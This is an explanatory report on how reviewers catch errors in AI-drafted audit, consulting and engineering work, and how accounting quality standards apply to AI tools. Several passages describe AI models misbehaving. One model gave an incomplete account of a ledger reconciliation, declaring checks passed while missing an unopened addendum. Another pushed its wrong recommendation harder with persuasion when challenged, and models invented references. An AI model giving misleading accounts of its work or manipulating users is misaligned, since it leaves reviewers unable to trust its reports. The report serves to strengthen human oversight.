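A reviewer who doubts a figure usually asks the person who produced it. The preparer may remember an email from the client that settled the point, or may hesitate and reveal that nobody thought about it. People do invent reasons after the fact, but a few follow-up questions often expose this.

When a model did the reasoning, the preparer may not know why the draft reaches its conclusion. Suppose a consulting partner asks an analyst why a report recommends closing twelve bank branches rather than ten. If the analyst asks the chatbot, it will generate a new explanation, which may be sensible but have nothing to do with how the number got into the draft.

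In Zyskind's experiment, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 new questions to be unstudied when asked for a plain yes or no in a separate session, but its ordinary answers stated this clearly for only 8% of them. The models also rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims about cited papers when asked to check each paper separately. Asking again can therefore be a useful test. But the second answers did not explain the first, and a reviewer who receives two conflicting answers still has to find out which one is right.

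A record made while the system was working is better evidence. Benchek and colleagues could trace one mistake to a document the model had never opened, because the system had logged every file it read. A preparer who pastes text from a chatbot into a memo usually has no log to show the reviewer.

### The preparer will say what was left undone

An accountant who could not obtain a contract will normally write "contract outstanding" in the file. This is partly professional habit and partly self-protection, since the reviewer may ask for the contract. People sometimes hide unfinished work, but they generally know it is unfinished.

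Benchek and colleagues traced one AI mistake through the log. The task concerned a simulated law firm that sometimes pays costs for its clients and recovers them later. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the record of these costs with the firm's accounts and find any that the firm had recorded wrongly. It reported that both balances were zero, that several other comparisons had passed, and that three entries worth $2,950 needed a new label. But it had not opened an addendum on the recovery of costs, so it missed $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded as an expense instead of as money to recover.

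The model did list one piece of unfinished work, a review of records for two other cases that the firm kept outside the system. This makes the answer more misleading, because a reader who sees one open item will tend to assume there are no others.

Omissions are the hardest of the five faults to spot because they leave nothing on the page to check. A reviewer can search for the title of an invented study, compare a distorted account of a real one with the original, see that two totals in the document disagree, and challenge faulty reasoning if the document sets it out. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to know what should have been there. An omission can even make a document look cleaner, as when the law firm's balances agreed at zero because nobody had entered the $23,500 in the account where it belonged.

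The FRC suggests that the reviewer of an AI summary may need to read the source material, and that the reviewer of an AI-written list of risks may first need to think of risks independently. Both take up much of the time that the tool was meant to save. The FRC also describes how a user can misinterpret a correct output. An auditor asks the tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts, then treats the result as a summary of the contracts as a whole and misses obligations unrelated to leases.

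Some models have become better at recognising when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The lowest rates were 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and 11%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model with a 4% rate that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would get fewer than two of the other 40 wrong. But models vary a great deal. Of the 26 that Topaz and colleagues tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to supply a reference at all often. Declining a question is also easier than noticing that a document has not been opened, because the question draws attention to what is missing.

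### Formatting does not change content

Firms usually format a document last, after reviewers have approved its content. This order makes sense with human staff, who may introduce a spelling mistake or lose a line while formatting but will not normally change the figures.

A language model that puts a document into a new template may write the whole text out again, which can change any word or number. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, a model had to split a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order.

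After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. After two edits, the figure was between about 3% and 6%. Most of the damage came from a few large failures rather than many small ones, so a reviewer who samples a handful of pages may see only clean ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it. Corruption is harder to notice because the document is still the right length.

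These edits were more demanding than applying a house style. Laban and colleagues found that models did worst at reorganising whole documents and better at small local changes, so ordinary tidying should be safer than the headline figure suggests. But an engineer might ask a model to move a schedule of 60 steel connections into the firm's template after a checker has approved the calculation. If the model changes one bolt size from 20 to 16 millimetres, the table will look just as neat, and the checker's signature will apply to a number the checker never saw.

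References are vulnerable in the same way. Even if a firm connects a model to a database of real publications, the model may still corrupt their details as it processes the search results, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026).

### Errors in one file do not predict errors in the next

Different people make different mistakes, so a manager who finds a serious error in one junior's file has reason to check that junior's other work, but not everyone else's. There have always been exceptions, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet template that the whole firm uses.

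When a firm gives everyone the same AI tool, common-cause errors become a normal risk rather than an exception. These errors recur across many documents or engagements because the work shares a tool, a model or a prompt. In an example from the FRC, an auditor has a tool assess a company's internal controls one at a time and then combine the results. The prompt does not tell the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. If the firm put that prompt in its library, every audit that used it could have the same gap, and each file would look normal beside the others.

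A second check is less effective when the preparer and the checker miss errors for the same reason. Suppose each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same model and it misses the same errors each time, one in ten does.

Using a model from another company as a reviewer may help less than one would hope. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both recorded the same kind of wrong cost adjustment, taken from the same source. *Crypto Accounting Bench* found the same pattern of errors in every family of models it tested, and suggests that the models share a limitation. This is thin evidence of how often models from different companies make the same mistakes, but it is enough to doubt that their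 errors are independent.

In *GhostCite*, models repeated real references from one run to the next much more consistently than invented ones. Topaz and colleagues tested models on 50 passages whose original authors had published a fabricated reference, and the models rarely produced the same fabrication. Many models invent sources, but the sources they invent vary, so a firm cannot protect itself with a list of known fakes.

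### People also make mistakes, and models have improved

People invented sources, copied old text and added columns wrongly long before language models existed. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors are common in the peer-reviewed literature. Many AI errors are also ordinary. For example, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted money in a simulated set of accounts because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission. A new trainee could easily do the same, and an experienced reviewer would know to ask for the donor's letter.

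Deloitte's in-house tool in Australia also ran on older models, including GPT-4o, and models have improved considerably since. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 4.8% of those from GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model. In the document-editing test, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. A current model would probably make fewer errors on Deloitte's citation task.

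A lower error rate per answer may not reduce the number of errors in a report. If a preparer used 20 answers, each with an independent 4.8% chance of a major error, the chance of at least one major error would be about 63%. Some newer models also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared newer and older versions of several Chinese models without internet access. The number of invented references per response rose in every pair, even where the proportion of references that were invented did not. Zyskind found that more capable models were better at judging whether a question was new, but their ordinary answers departed further from that judgement.

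Three of the assumptions are weaker for AI-assisted work but still partly hold, and improvements in the models help these most. Errors still gather in the hard parts to a fair extent, so it still makes sense to spend the most review time there, but the routine parts need more than a glance. A preparer who has worked through the AI's output can still explain it, and some models now flag where their output is uncertain. How far each assumption holds depends on the model and on what the preparer did with its output.

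The other four assumptions do not justify skipping a check. A citation in AI-drafted text is not evidence that anyone has opened the source, and polished prose is not evidence of care, because a model produces both whether or not the content is right. Approval of a draft does not cover a version that a model has since rewritten. When many teams share a tool or a prompt, an error in one file is a reason to check the others for the same error. A lower error rate makes each of these checks less likely to find a problem, but reviewers still cannot tell from the text alone which documents need them.

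## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

A reviewer who relies on the wrong assumptions may still catch most errors, but few researchers have measured this with auditors, accountants or engineers. Most experiments that count errors involve consultants, doctors or programmers. Many of them test people who use an AI answer to reach a decision, which is closer to a preparer's job than a reviewer's. These experiments are still the best evidence of how trained professionals handle well-written but wrong answers.

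### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

In 2023 academic researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large strategy firm, and published the full results in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. About half developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Those who used GPT-4 worked faster and received much higher marks from graders than those who didn't.

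The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth, a problem the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. A spreadsheet appeared to hold all the necessary figures, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 got it wrong if someone simply pasted in the whole exercise. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 plus an introduction to writing prompts it was 60%. The difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant, so the introduction may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

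The consultants with AI also stopped sooner. They spent about 31 minutes on the problem, or 26 if they had received the introduction, while those without AI spent 38.

Other BCG consultants and business students then marked the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, without knowing the right answer. Recommendations written without AI averaged 5.9 out of ten, and those from the two AI groups averaged 6.9 and 7.3. AI use raised the marks of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A partner who read only the final text would probably have found the AI-assisted mistakes more convincing than mistakes made without AI.

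This was a single problem, chosen because a 2023 model failed at it, and current models might well solve it. The result is evidence of how people handle a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how often AI gives one. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's account of the experiment, also reports that on tasks that suited the model, people's efforts to improve the output could make it worse.

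Later work looked at how consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes an analysis of 72 BCG consultants who wrote a total of 4,339 prompts while working on a similar brand problem. When they questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics to support it. When they challenged it further, it apologized and reassured them, then used a wider range of persuasive appeals, but kept the same conclusion. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. Together with Zyskind's results, these findings suggest that asking a narrow question in a new session is a better test than arguing in the old one.

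### Doctors and machine-drafted work

Medicine has more experiments with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

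The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors given faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the faulty cases, nearly 29 points below the other group. They overcame the planted errors more often than not, but not often enough for their review to be the only safeguard. Both groups had AI, so the trial did not measure how they would have done without it.

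People do much better in some conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with a fresh memory of the conversation. Even so, omissions are particularly hard to notice, according to the review. An audit manager reading the warranty memo is in a weaker position than the clinician, because the manager never saw most of the invoices.

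### Automation bias and its causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of resulting error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a manager accepts a false failure rate. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a manager doesn't ask about a missing contract because the AI left it off its list of open items.

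Trust in the tool is the most obvious cause. When a tool has been right all month, its user has good reason to check less, and then also checks less when the tool is wrong. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, and the radiologists followed many of the wrong ones.

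| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table also shows that the three experience groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a firm that looked only at routine performance would see little difference between its junior and senior staff. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The study used a fictional AI product that was designed to be wrong often, so these percentages do not transfer to a real tool.

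Accountants seem to differ by seniority in a similar way. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie on accountants who use AI software. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's displayed confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output unchanged, even when the system had marked it as uncertain. This is awkward for professional firms because junior staff usually prepare the work and so see the AI output first.

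Some experienced people trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, reports two experiments on auditors who received AI-supported advice from specialists. Auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their own skills defensively discounted good advice. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes related experiments in which highly experienced auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. A firm's average level of trust in AI could therefore look about right even though its juniors trust the tool too much and its partners trust it too little.

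The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In the BCG experiment, consultants with AI chose to finish early, so lack of time does not explain their mistakes. In the trial in Pakistan, both groups of doctors had the same time limit. The work a check takes may matter more than the deadline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A reviewer with enough time may still skip a check that means requesting a contract from the client and reading 60 pages.

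The last cause is the order in which reviewers see the draft and the evidence. A manager who opens the warranty memo first reads the claims data with the memo's £4 million figure in mind. If the same manager had seen the data first, they might have expected £6 million and looked for the reason for the difference. Ordinary review has this weakness too, since reviewers start from someone else's draft. The evidence that order matters for AI output comes mainly from tests of the remedy.

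### Remedies

Requiring people to make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation is among the better-supported remedies. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this makes them rely less on wrong recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version for accountants. The accountant records an independent estimate, then sees the AI's answer with links to its sources and a statement of its uncertainty. The accountant next answers whether they agree with the AI, what evidence only one of them used, and where their reasoning differs. The accountant then signs a conclusion, and every step stays on file.

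Nobody has yet validated this procedure, and it would suit some kinds of work better than others. A manager can estimate a warranty provision before reading the memo, but cannot usefully predict the 140 or so references in Deloitte's Australian report.

A reference is more useful if it makes the claim quick to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations of an AI's answer increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. By that logic, a link that opens the contract at the right clause should help, because the reviewer can confirm the claim in seconds. A paragraph explaining why the clause is important may only make the claim more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping* similarly reports that, in medicine, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

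An AI agent can also show the reviewer a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of such displays. With the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, so a firm that relied on staff feedback would probably have overestimated the display's benefit.

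Training has a mixed record. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, though they might have done worse without it. At BCG, the group given an introduction to prompting did no better than the other AI group and possibly worse, but the introduction covered how to use the tool effectively, not how to find its mistakes. In Choi and Xie's research, showing the AI's uncertainty helped senior accountants more than juniors. There is little direct evidence on whether warnings help human reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models reviewed code that came with misleading notes. Removing the notes restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning the models about them did not.

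Many firms rely on accountability, since the partner who signs the report has a reputation to lose. The BCG consultants also had a stake in doing well, because the worst 5% lost recognition that counted towards their annual bonus and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%. This financial stake was not enough to prevent mistakes. The experiment does not show whether accountability reduces them, because all three groups had the same incentives.

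A second AI system can also search for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. This is more encouraging than the evidence that different companies' models make the same accounting mistakes. Their errors overlap, but several checkers still find more errors than one does alone. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

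### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

The experiments gave people one task or a few cases, but in practice a preparer who works twice as fast sends the reviewer twice as much to read.

The most detailed study of this, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts it. Output rose from 21 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

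The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

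Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems do not lead to a reversal.

The reviewers did not check AI work less closely than other work. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Changes labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects. AI-assisted changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Human comments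 per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no trace of AI use. Extra volume from AI may therefore reduce the attention that human-written work gets as well.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI review. The results do not support the idea that using AI solves the problem of having too much to review. Interviews suggested that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% considered them a major one.

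These results are less reassuring for a professional firm because errors in a written report are harder to detect and reverse than errors in software. Developers can run automated tests every time they change a program, so a reviewer who approves without comment may be relying on tests that have already passed. If software fails after release, the failure is often visible and the company can restore the earlier version. Few such tests exist for a consulting report. A script can check whether links open, totals add up and cited works exist, but it cannot easily tell whether the evidence supports closing twelve bank branches. If that recommendation is wrong, the client may have closed the branches before anyone notices.

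Some professional work is closer to software because it can be tested. An engineer can recalculate a beam with a second program, and an accountant can test whether a ledger balances. A firm could let the output of such work grow faster than human review with less risk, provided that the tests cover the errors that matter. The software company's flat reversal rate is not evidence that a firm could do the same with AI-drafted market studies or legal analyses.

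### Whether the same reviewers catch fewer AI errors

Researchers have not yet established whether the same reviewers catch fewer errors in AI drafts than in drafts written by people. What reviewers believe about the author and the kind of errors in the draft could both make a difference.

Some experiments test whether labelling work as AI-assisted changes how reviewers rate it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), programmers reviewed four pieces of code, each randomly labelled as the work of a senior or junior author who had or had not used AI. The AI label did not bias their ratings, but the seniority label did. By contrast, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments with German academic theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. The difference may come from how normal AI use is in each field. Both results concern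 ratings, and a reviewer can rate a document lower without finding more of its mistakes.

An experiment that changes only the label holds the errors constant, so it cannot measure the second effect. Reviewers who are used to looking for weak judgements could miss more errors in AI drafts if those drafts contain more invented sources and changed figures, even with no bias about the author. To test that, researchers would need to give auditors real drafts by junior staff and by AI, independently identify all the errors, and count how many the auditors find in each. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes fairly close in one respect, because it gave machine-learning researchers an hour to search an AI-written paper for 36 planted errors. But they all had the same paper, and the experiment compared people with and without an AI checking aid.

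In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) registered a plan to give about 300 accountants tasks such as reconciling accounts, with and without AI, and to examine their errors. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on whether automating part of an audit makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse. Both studies would test people who do the work, so neither would establish how well managers review it.

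Another weakness of planted errors is that researchers plant a lot of them. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the faulty group's recommendations were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 later suggestions to the radiologists. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones people catch, because people are more likely to miss something rare. Its attempt to check this against natural errors failed because the drafting model, a version of Anthropic's Haiku, made none in 140 briefs. As models improve, a reviewer may read hundreds of clean drafts before reaching one with an error, and no experiment has yet reproduced those conditions.

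## What quality management standards ask of accounting firms

Quality management standards for accounting firms govern decisions made by the firm rather than by individual audit managers, such as how many memos a manager has to read, which AI tools preparers use and whether anyone reviews the work later. The main international standard, ISQM 1, has applied since December 2022. The IAASB finished writing it in 2020, before generative AI reached accounting firms, so firms have to apply its general wording about risk and technology to AI.

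ISQM 1 requires each firm to work out what could go wrong in its own practice and respond to it, whereas firms could largely satisfy the previous standard by adopting a fixed list of policies. Under ISQM 1, a firm sets quality objectives, identifies risks to them, designs responses, monitors whether the responses work, finds and remedies the causes of any failure, and repeats the process.

### One AI risk through the whole cycle

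Suppose the firm that audits the appliance maker has 400 audit clients and has given all its auditors a chatbot for drafting memos. ISQM 1 itself sets most of the quality objectives, including two that are relevant to the chatbot. The firm must obtain, maintain and use appropriate technology, and its teams must exercise appropriate professional judgement.

The firm next identifies its quality risks. A quality risk is one that has a reasonable possibility of happening and of interfering with an objective, either alone or together with other risks. The description of a risk needs to be specific enough to act on. For example, "the chatbot supplies a source that does not exist or does not support the claim, and the reviewer accepts it" is more useful than "AI may be inaccurate." Both errors in this example are plausible, because models often invent references and people readily accept a machine's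 output.

The responses are the policies and procedures that deal with the risk. The firm might require the preparer to open every source and attach the page that supports the claim, and stop the manager from signing off a memo until the pages are attached.

After three months, someone outside the audit teams monitors the response by looking up every source in 20 memos. Three cite studies that do not exist. The firm then has to decide whether these findings amount to a deficiency in its system and, if so, how severe and widespread it is. *IFAC guide helps smaller firms monitor quality management systems*, an FM magazine article on advice from the global federation of accountancy bodies, describes investigating root causes as part of this evaluation. That makes sense, because a firm can hardly judge how far a problem has spread before it knows the cause.

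The firm already knew that chatbots hallucinate and designed a response to that risk, so a root cause analysis has to explain why the response failed, not stop at "the AI hallucinated". Perhaps all three preparers attached the right pages, the manager signed, and the preparers then asked the chatbot to put the memo into the firm's template. While doing so, the chatbot may have completed some half-finished citations. More training on checking sources would do little to prevent that. The remedy is to change the order of work so that no memo goes through a model after review, or to review it again if it does.

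The firm corrects the three files and considers whether any audit report it has already issued might be wrong. Later it tests whether the new order of work solved the problem. Once a year, the person with ultimate responsibility for the system concludes whether it gives reasonable assurance of good work.

ISQM 1 did not cover Deloitte's Australian welfare report, but the firm's explanation that staff had not followed its review process would be only the start of a root-cause analysis of this kind.

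### The two American standards

The United States has two standards of its own, *SQMS 1* and the PCAOB's *QC 1000*. SQMS 1 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and follows ISQM 1 closely. A firm that has private and listed clients must comply with both.

| | ISQM 1 | SQMS 1 | QC 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Audits and reviews of financial statements, other assurance and related services | Similar work under AICPA standards, mostly for private companies and non-profit bodies | Work under PCAOB standards, mainly audits of listed companies and of brokers and dealers |
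| Applies from | 15 December 2022 | 15 December 2025 | 15 December 2026 |
| Annual conclusion | Stays with the firm, where regulators can inspect it | Stays with the firm, where peer reviewers can examine it | Goes to the PCAOB on a form |

QC 1000 also applies to firms outside the United States. According to PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026), even a firm that plays a substantial role in another firm's audit, rather than leading the audit itself, needs a compliant quality control system. A British firm that audits the largest subsidiary of a company listed in New York could therefore be subject to both ISQM 1 and QC 1000.

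All three standards use the same basic cycle, but QC 1000 prescribes more of the responses to quality risks. PCAOB staff say that a firm's own responses matter just as much and that the prescribed ones will not be enough on their own. Every quality risk needs at least one response, and a policy without a procedure can count as one. For AI, a policy alone looks weak. In Australia, Deloitte did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI.

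In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments meant to cut compliance costs and bring QC 1000 closer to the other standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, approved them on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026). Registered firms that do no audits under the board's standards no longer have to design a quality control system for such audits. The largest firms no longer need an outside person to review their annual evaluation.

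Under another amendment, if a firm has two responses to the same risk and one fails, it can take the other into account when deciding whether its system has a deficiency. This is reasonable if the second check is independent of the first. For example, the risk is under control if preparers skip the source check but managers open the sources themselves. But an AI reviewer built on the same model as the drafting tool may well miss what the first check missed.

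### A tool that works as designed and writes something false

QC 1000 requires a firm's technology to have the capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability and security that its engagements need. In ordinary IT usage, a system with these qualities can handle its load, keeps data complete and unaltered, recovers from faults, is usable when needed, performs consistently and keeps intruders out.

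Under a narrow reading of the six qualities, a chatbot could meet all six and still give a false failure rate for kitchen appliances, which is the fault that matters most. It does not crash or leak data, the text on the screen is exactly what the model generated, and it produces plausible text, as its developer intended.

PCAOB staff read them more broadly, saying that integrity and reliability may be relatively more important for data analytics and AI tools used on engagements, "to ensure the accuracy of outputs" behind engagement decisions. A firm could therefore not defend a tool merely by showing that it had worked without interruption. The board has not approved this staff view as a rule.

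ISQM 1 addresses the false failure rate more directly. Its explanatory material suggests that a firm consider whether an application operates as designed and, separately, whether its outputs suit the purpose people will use them for. A chatbot can operate as designed and still produce outputs that are unsuitable for that purpose.

Neither standard sets a required level of accuracy. QC 1000 requires technology to be good enough for the firm to perform its engagements properly, so the accuracy needed depends on the task. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be fine for suggesting questions to ask a client, but it is not good enough for legal citations that nobody will check. The firm has to decide what accuracy it needs, and an inspector may later disagree with that decision.

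Some failures come from how people use the tool. In the FRC's example, an auditor asked for leases and took the answer as a summary of whole contracts. The output was correct, so greater integrity or reliability in the tool would not have helped. The firm would need a response that addresses this use, such as a standard prompt or a rule that the reviewer sees the question as well as the answer.

The standards fit AI less well when a firm uses it as one of its own controls. PCAOB staff say that if a firm has tested the general controls over an automated check and found them effective all year, evidence that the check worked once may be sufficient. This "test of one" suits conventional software, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input, but not a language model that searches memos for false references, because the model may catch an invented study one day and miss it the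 next. The models in the bookkeeping tests by Benchek and colleagues were similarly inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Because the staff say only that one test "may" be enough, a firm can and should ask for more evidence that an AI check works.

### Technological resource or junior team member

The standards divide a firm's resources into people, technology, and intellectual resources such as methods and templates. People need competence and time, and those with less experience also need direction, supervision and review. Technology must be suitable, and the firm must approve and maintain it. An engagement team consists of individuals, so a language model cannot be a member, regardless of how much of the audit it does.

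PCAOB staff classify people by function rather than legal form. When a firm decides whether an outside contractor counts as its own personnel, the relevant criteria include whether the firm controls what work the person does and how, how long the arrangement lasts, and whether the person works on one assignment or many. An AI agent that works all year only on the firm's audits and follows the firm's instructions would meet most of these criteria, but they apply only to individuals.

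Whether generative AI is classed as technology or treated like a junior team member affects who reviews its output. Under the FRC's audit standard, a partner may ordinarily depend on the firm's programme for approved technology, but the team still has to review the work of its junior members. There is a risk that people treat approval of the tool as approval of its output.

The risk is limited with a chatbot because the auditor who pastes its text into a memo is a team member, and someone more senior reviews that auditor's work, including the pasted text. An agent weakens this arrangement. If it selects the sample, reads the invoices, computes the total and drafts the memo, the only human work below the manager's level may be instructing the agent.

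EY began giving AI agents to its audit teams worldwide in April 2026 and plans to use them in each step of an audit within two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026). KPMG trialled an AI-driven audit of an unnamed FTSE 250 company alongside a conventional one, as Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*. Running both suggests that KPMG was not yet ready to rely on the agents alone, and it is a good way to find out what they miss.

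Treating an agent more like a junior would bring its work under review by default. A manager would give it tasks it does well, check the work in progress and expect mistakes. Managers already know how to do this, and a firm could write it into its policies without waiting for a new standard. ISQM 1 offers a basis for it by requiring the extent of supervision and review to suit the resources available to the team.

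Comparing an agent to a junior is also misleading, because several of the assumptions that justify trusting a junior are weaker for an agent. Managers can reasonably check a junior's work less closely after a few months of good results. They have less reason to do so with an agent, particularly if the vendor has changed the model in the meantime. A thousand copies of the agent may also share the same mistake.

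A firm that thought of the agent only as a colleague could neglect its duties as a software owner. It has to test the agent, control its versions and get information from the vendor, none of which is part of managing trainees. It could also become less clear who is responsible. Unlike a junior auditor, the agent has no ethical duties and no career to lose. If the agent is seen as a "team member", people may blame it for a mistake, even though one person chose to use it and another signed off on the work.

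Firms can apply both sets of duties by approving and maintaining the agent as technology and reviewing its output as closely as they would a first-week trainee's. They would not relax this review over time, as they usually do with trainees. However, this much review uses up part of the time the agent saves.

### Monitoring after release

A tool that passed its tests in March may behave differently in September because the vendor has updated the model. Auditors may also have started using a tool approved for summarising contracts to look for missing contracts. Users may check its output less as they get used to it.

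The firm first has to know which tools are in use, because it cannot monitor a tool it does not know about. In its *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), the IAASB notes that AI tools have become cheap and accessible enough for engagement teams to introduce their own without the firm's approval. It thinks those tools should meet the same quality standards as approved ones. The Australian case shows that people may use other tools even when the firm has an approved platform.

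QC 1000 does not require a firm to monitor every response every year. According to PCAOB staff, if a response has not changed since the last check, the firm must still consider whether the old results remain a reasonable basis for its evaluation. With AI, a response may look unchanged because the policy's wording is the same, even though the underlying model is new.

A firm's monitoring of its vendors can have similar gaps. The firm may rely partly on a service auditor's report, in which an independent auditor describes and tests the vendor's controls. If the report covers only the period through June and the firm evaluates its quality control system in December, PCAOB staff leave it to the firm to decide whether to ask for a letter covering the months in between. The firm might not need one for a payroll system, but if the vendor replaced the language model in August, the firm should at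 least ask what changed.

Firms also collect useful evidence from ordinary work, such as the number of corrections that managers make to AI drafts. If that number falls, the tool may have improved, or the managers may have stopped checking the drafts. To find out which, someone independent has to recheck a sample of the drafts that managers passed without changes.

QC 1000 requires a firm to inspect at least one completed engagement for each partner on a regular cycle. A firm could meet that schedule and still seldom inspect an audit in which an AI tool was used for important work. PCAOB staff suggest shorter cycles for new partners, for partners with recent bad findings and after mergers. They also mention audits affected by a newly adopted accounting standard, and a firm could reasonably treat audits that use a newly released AI tool the same way.

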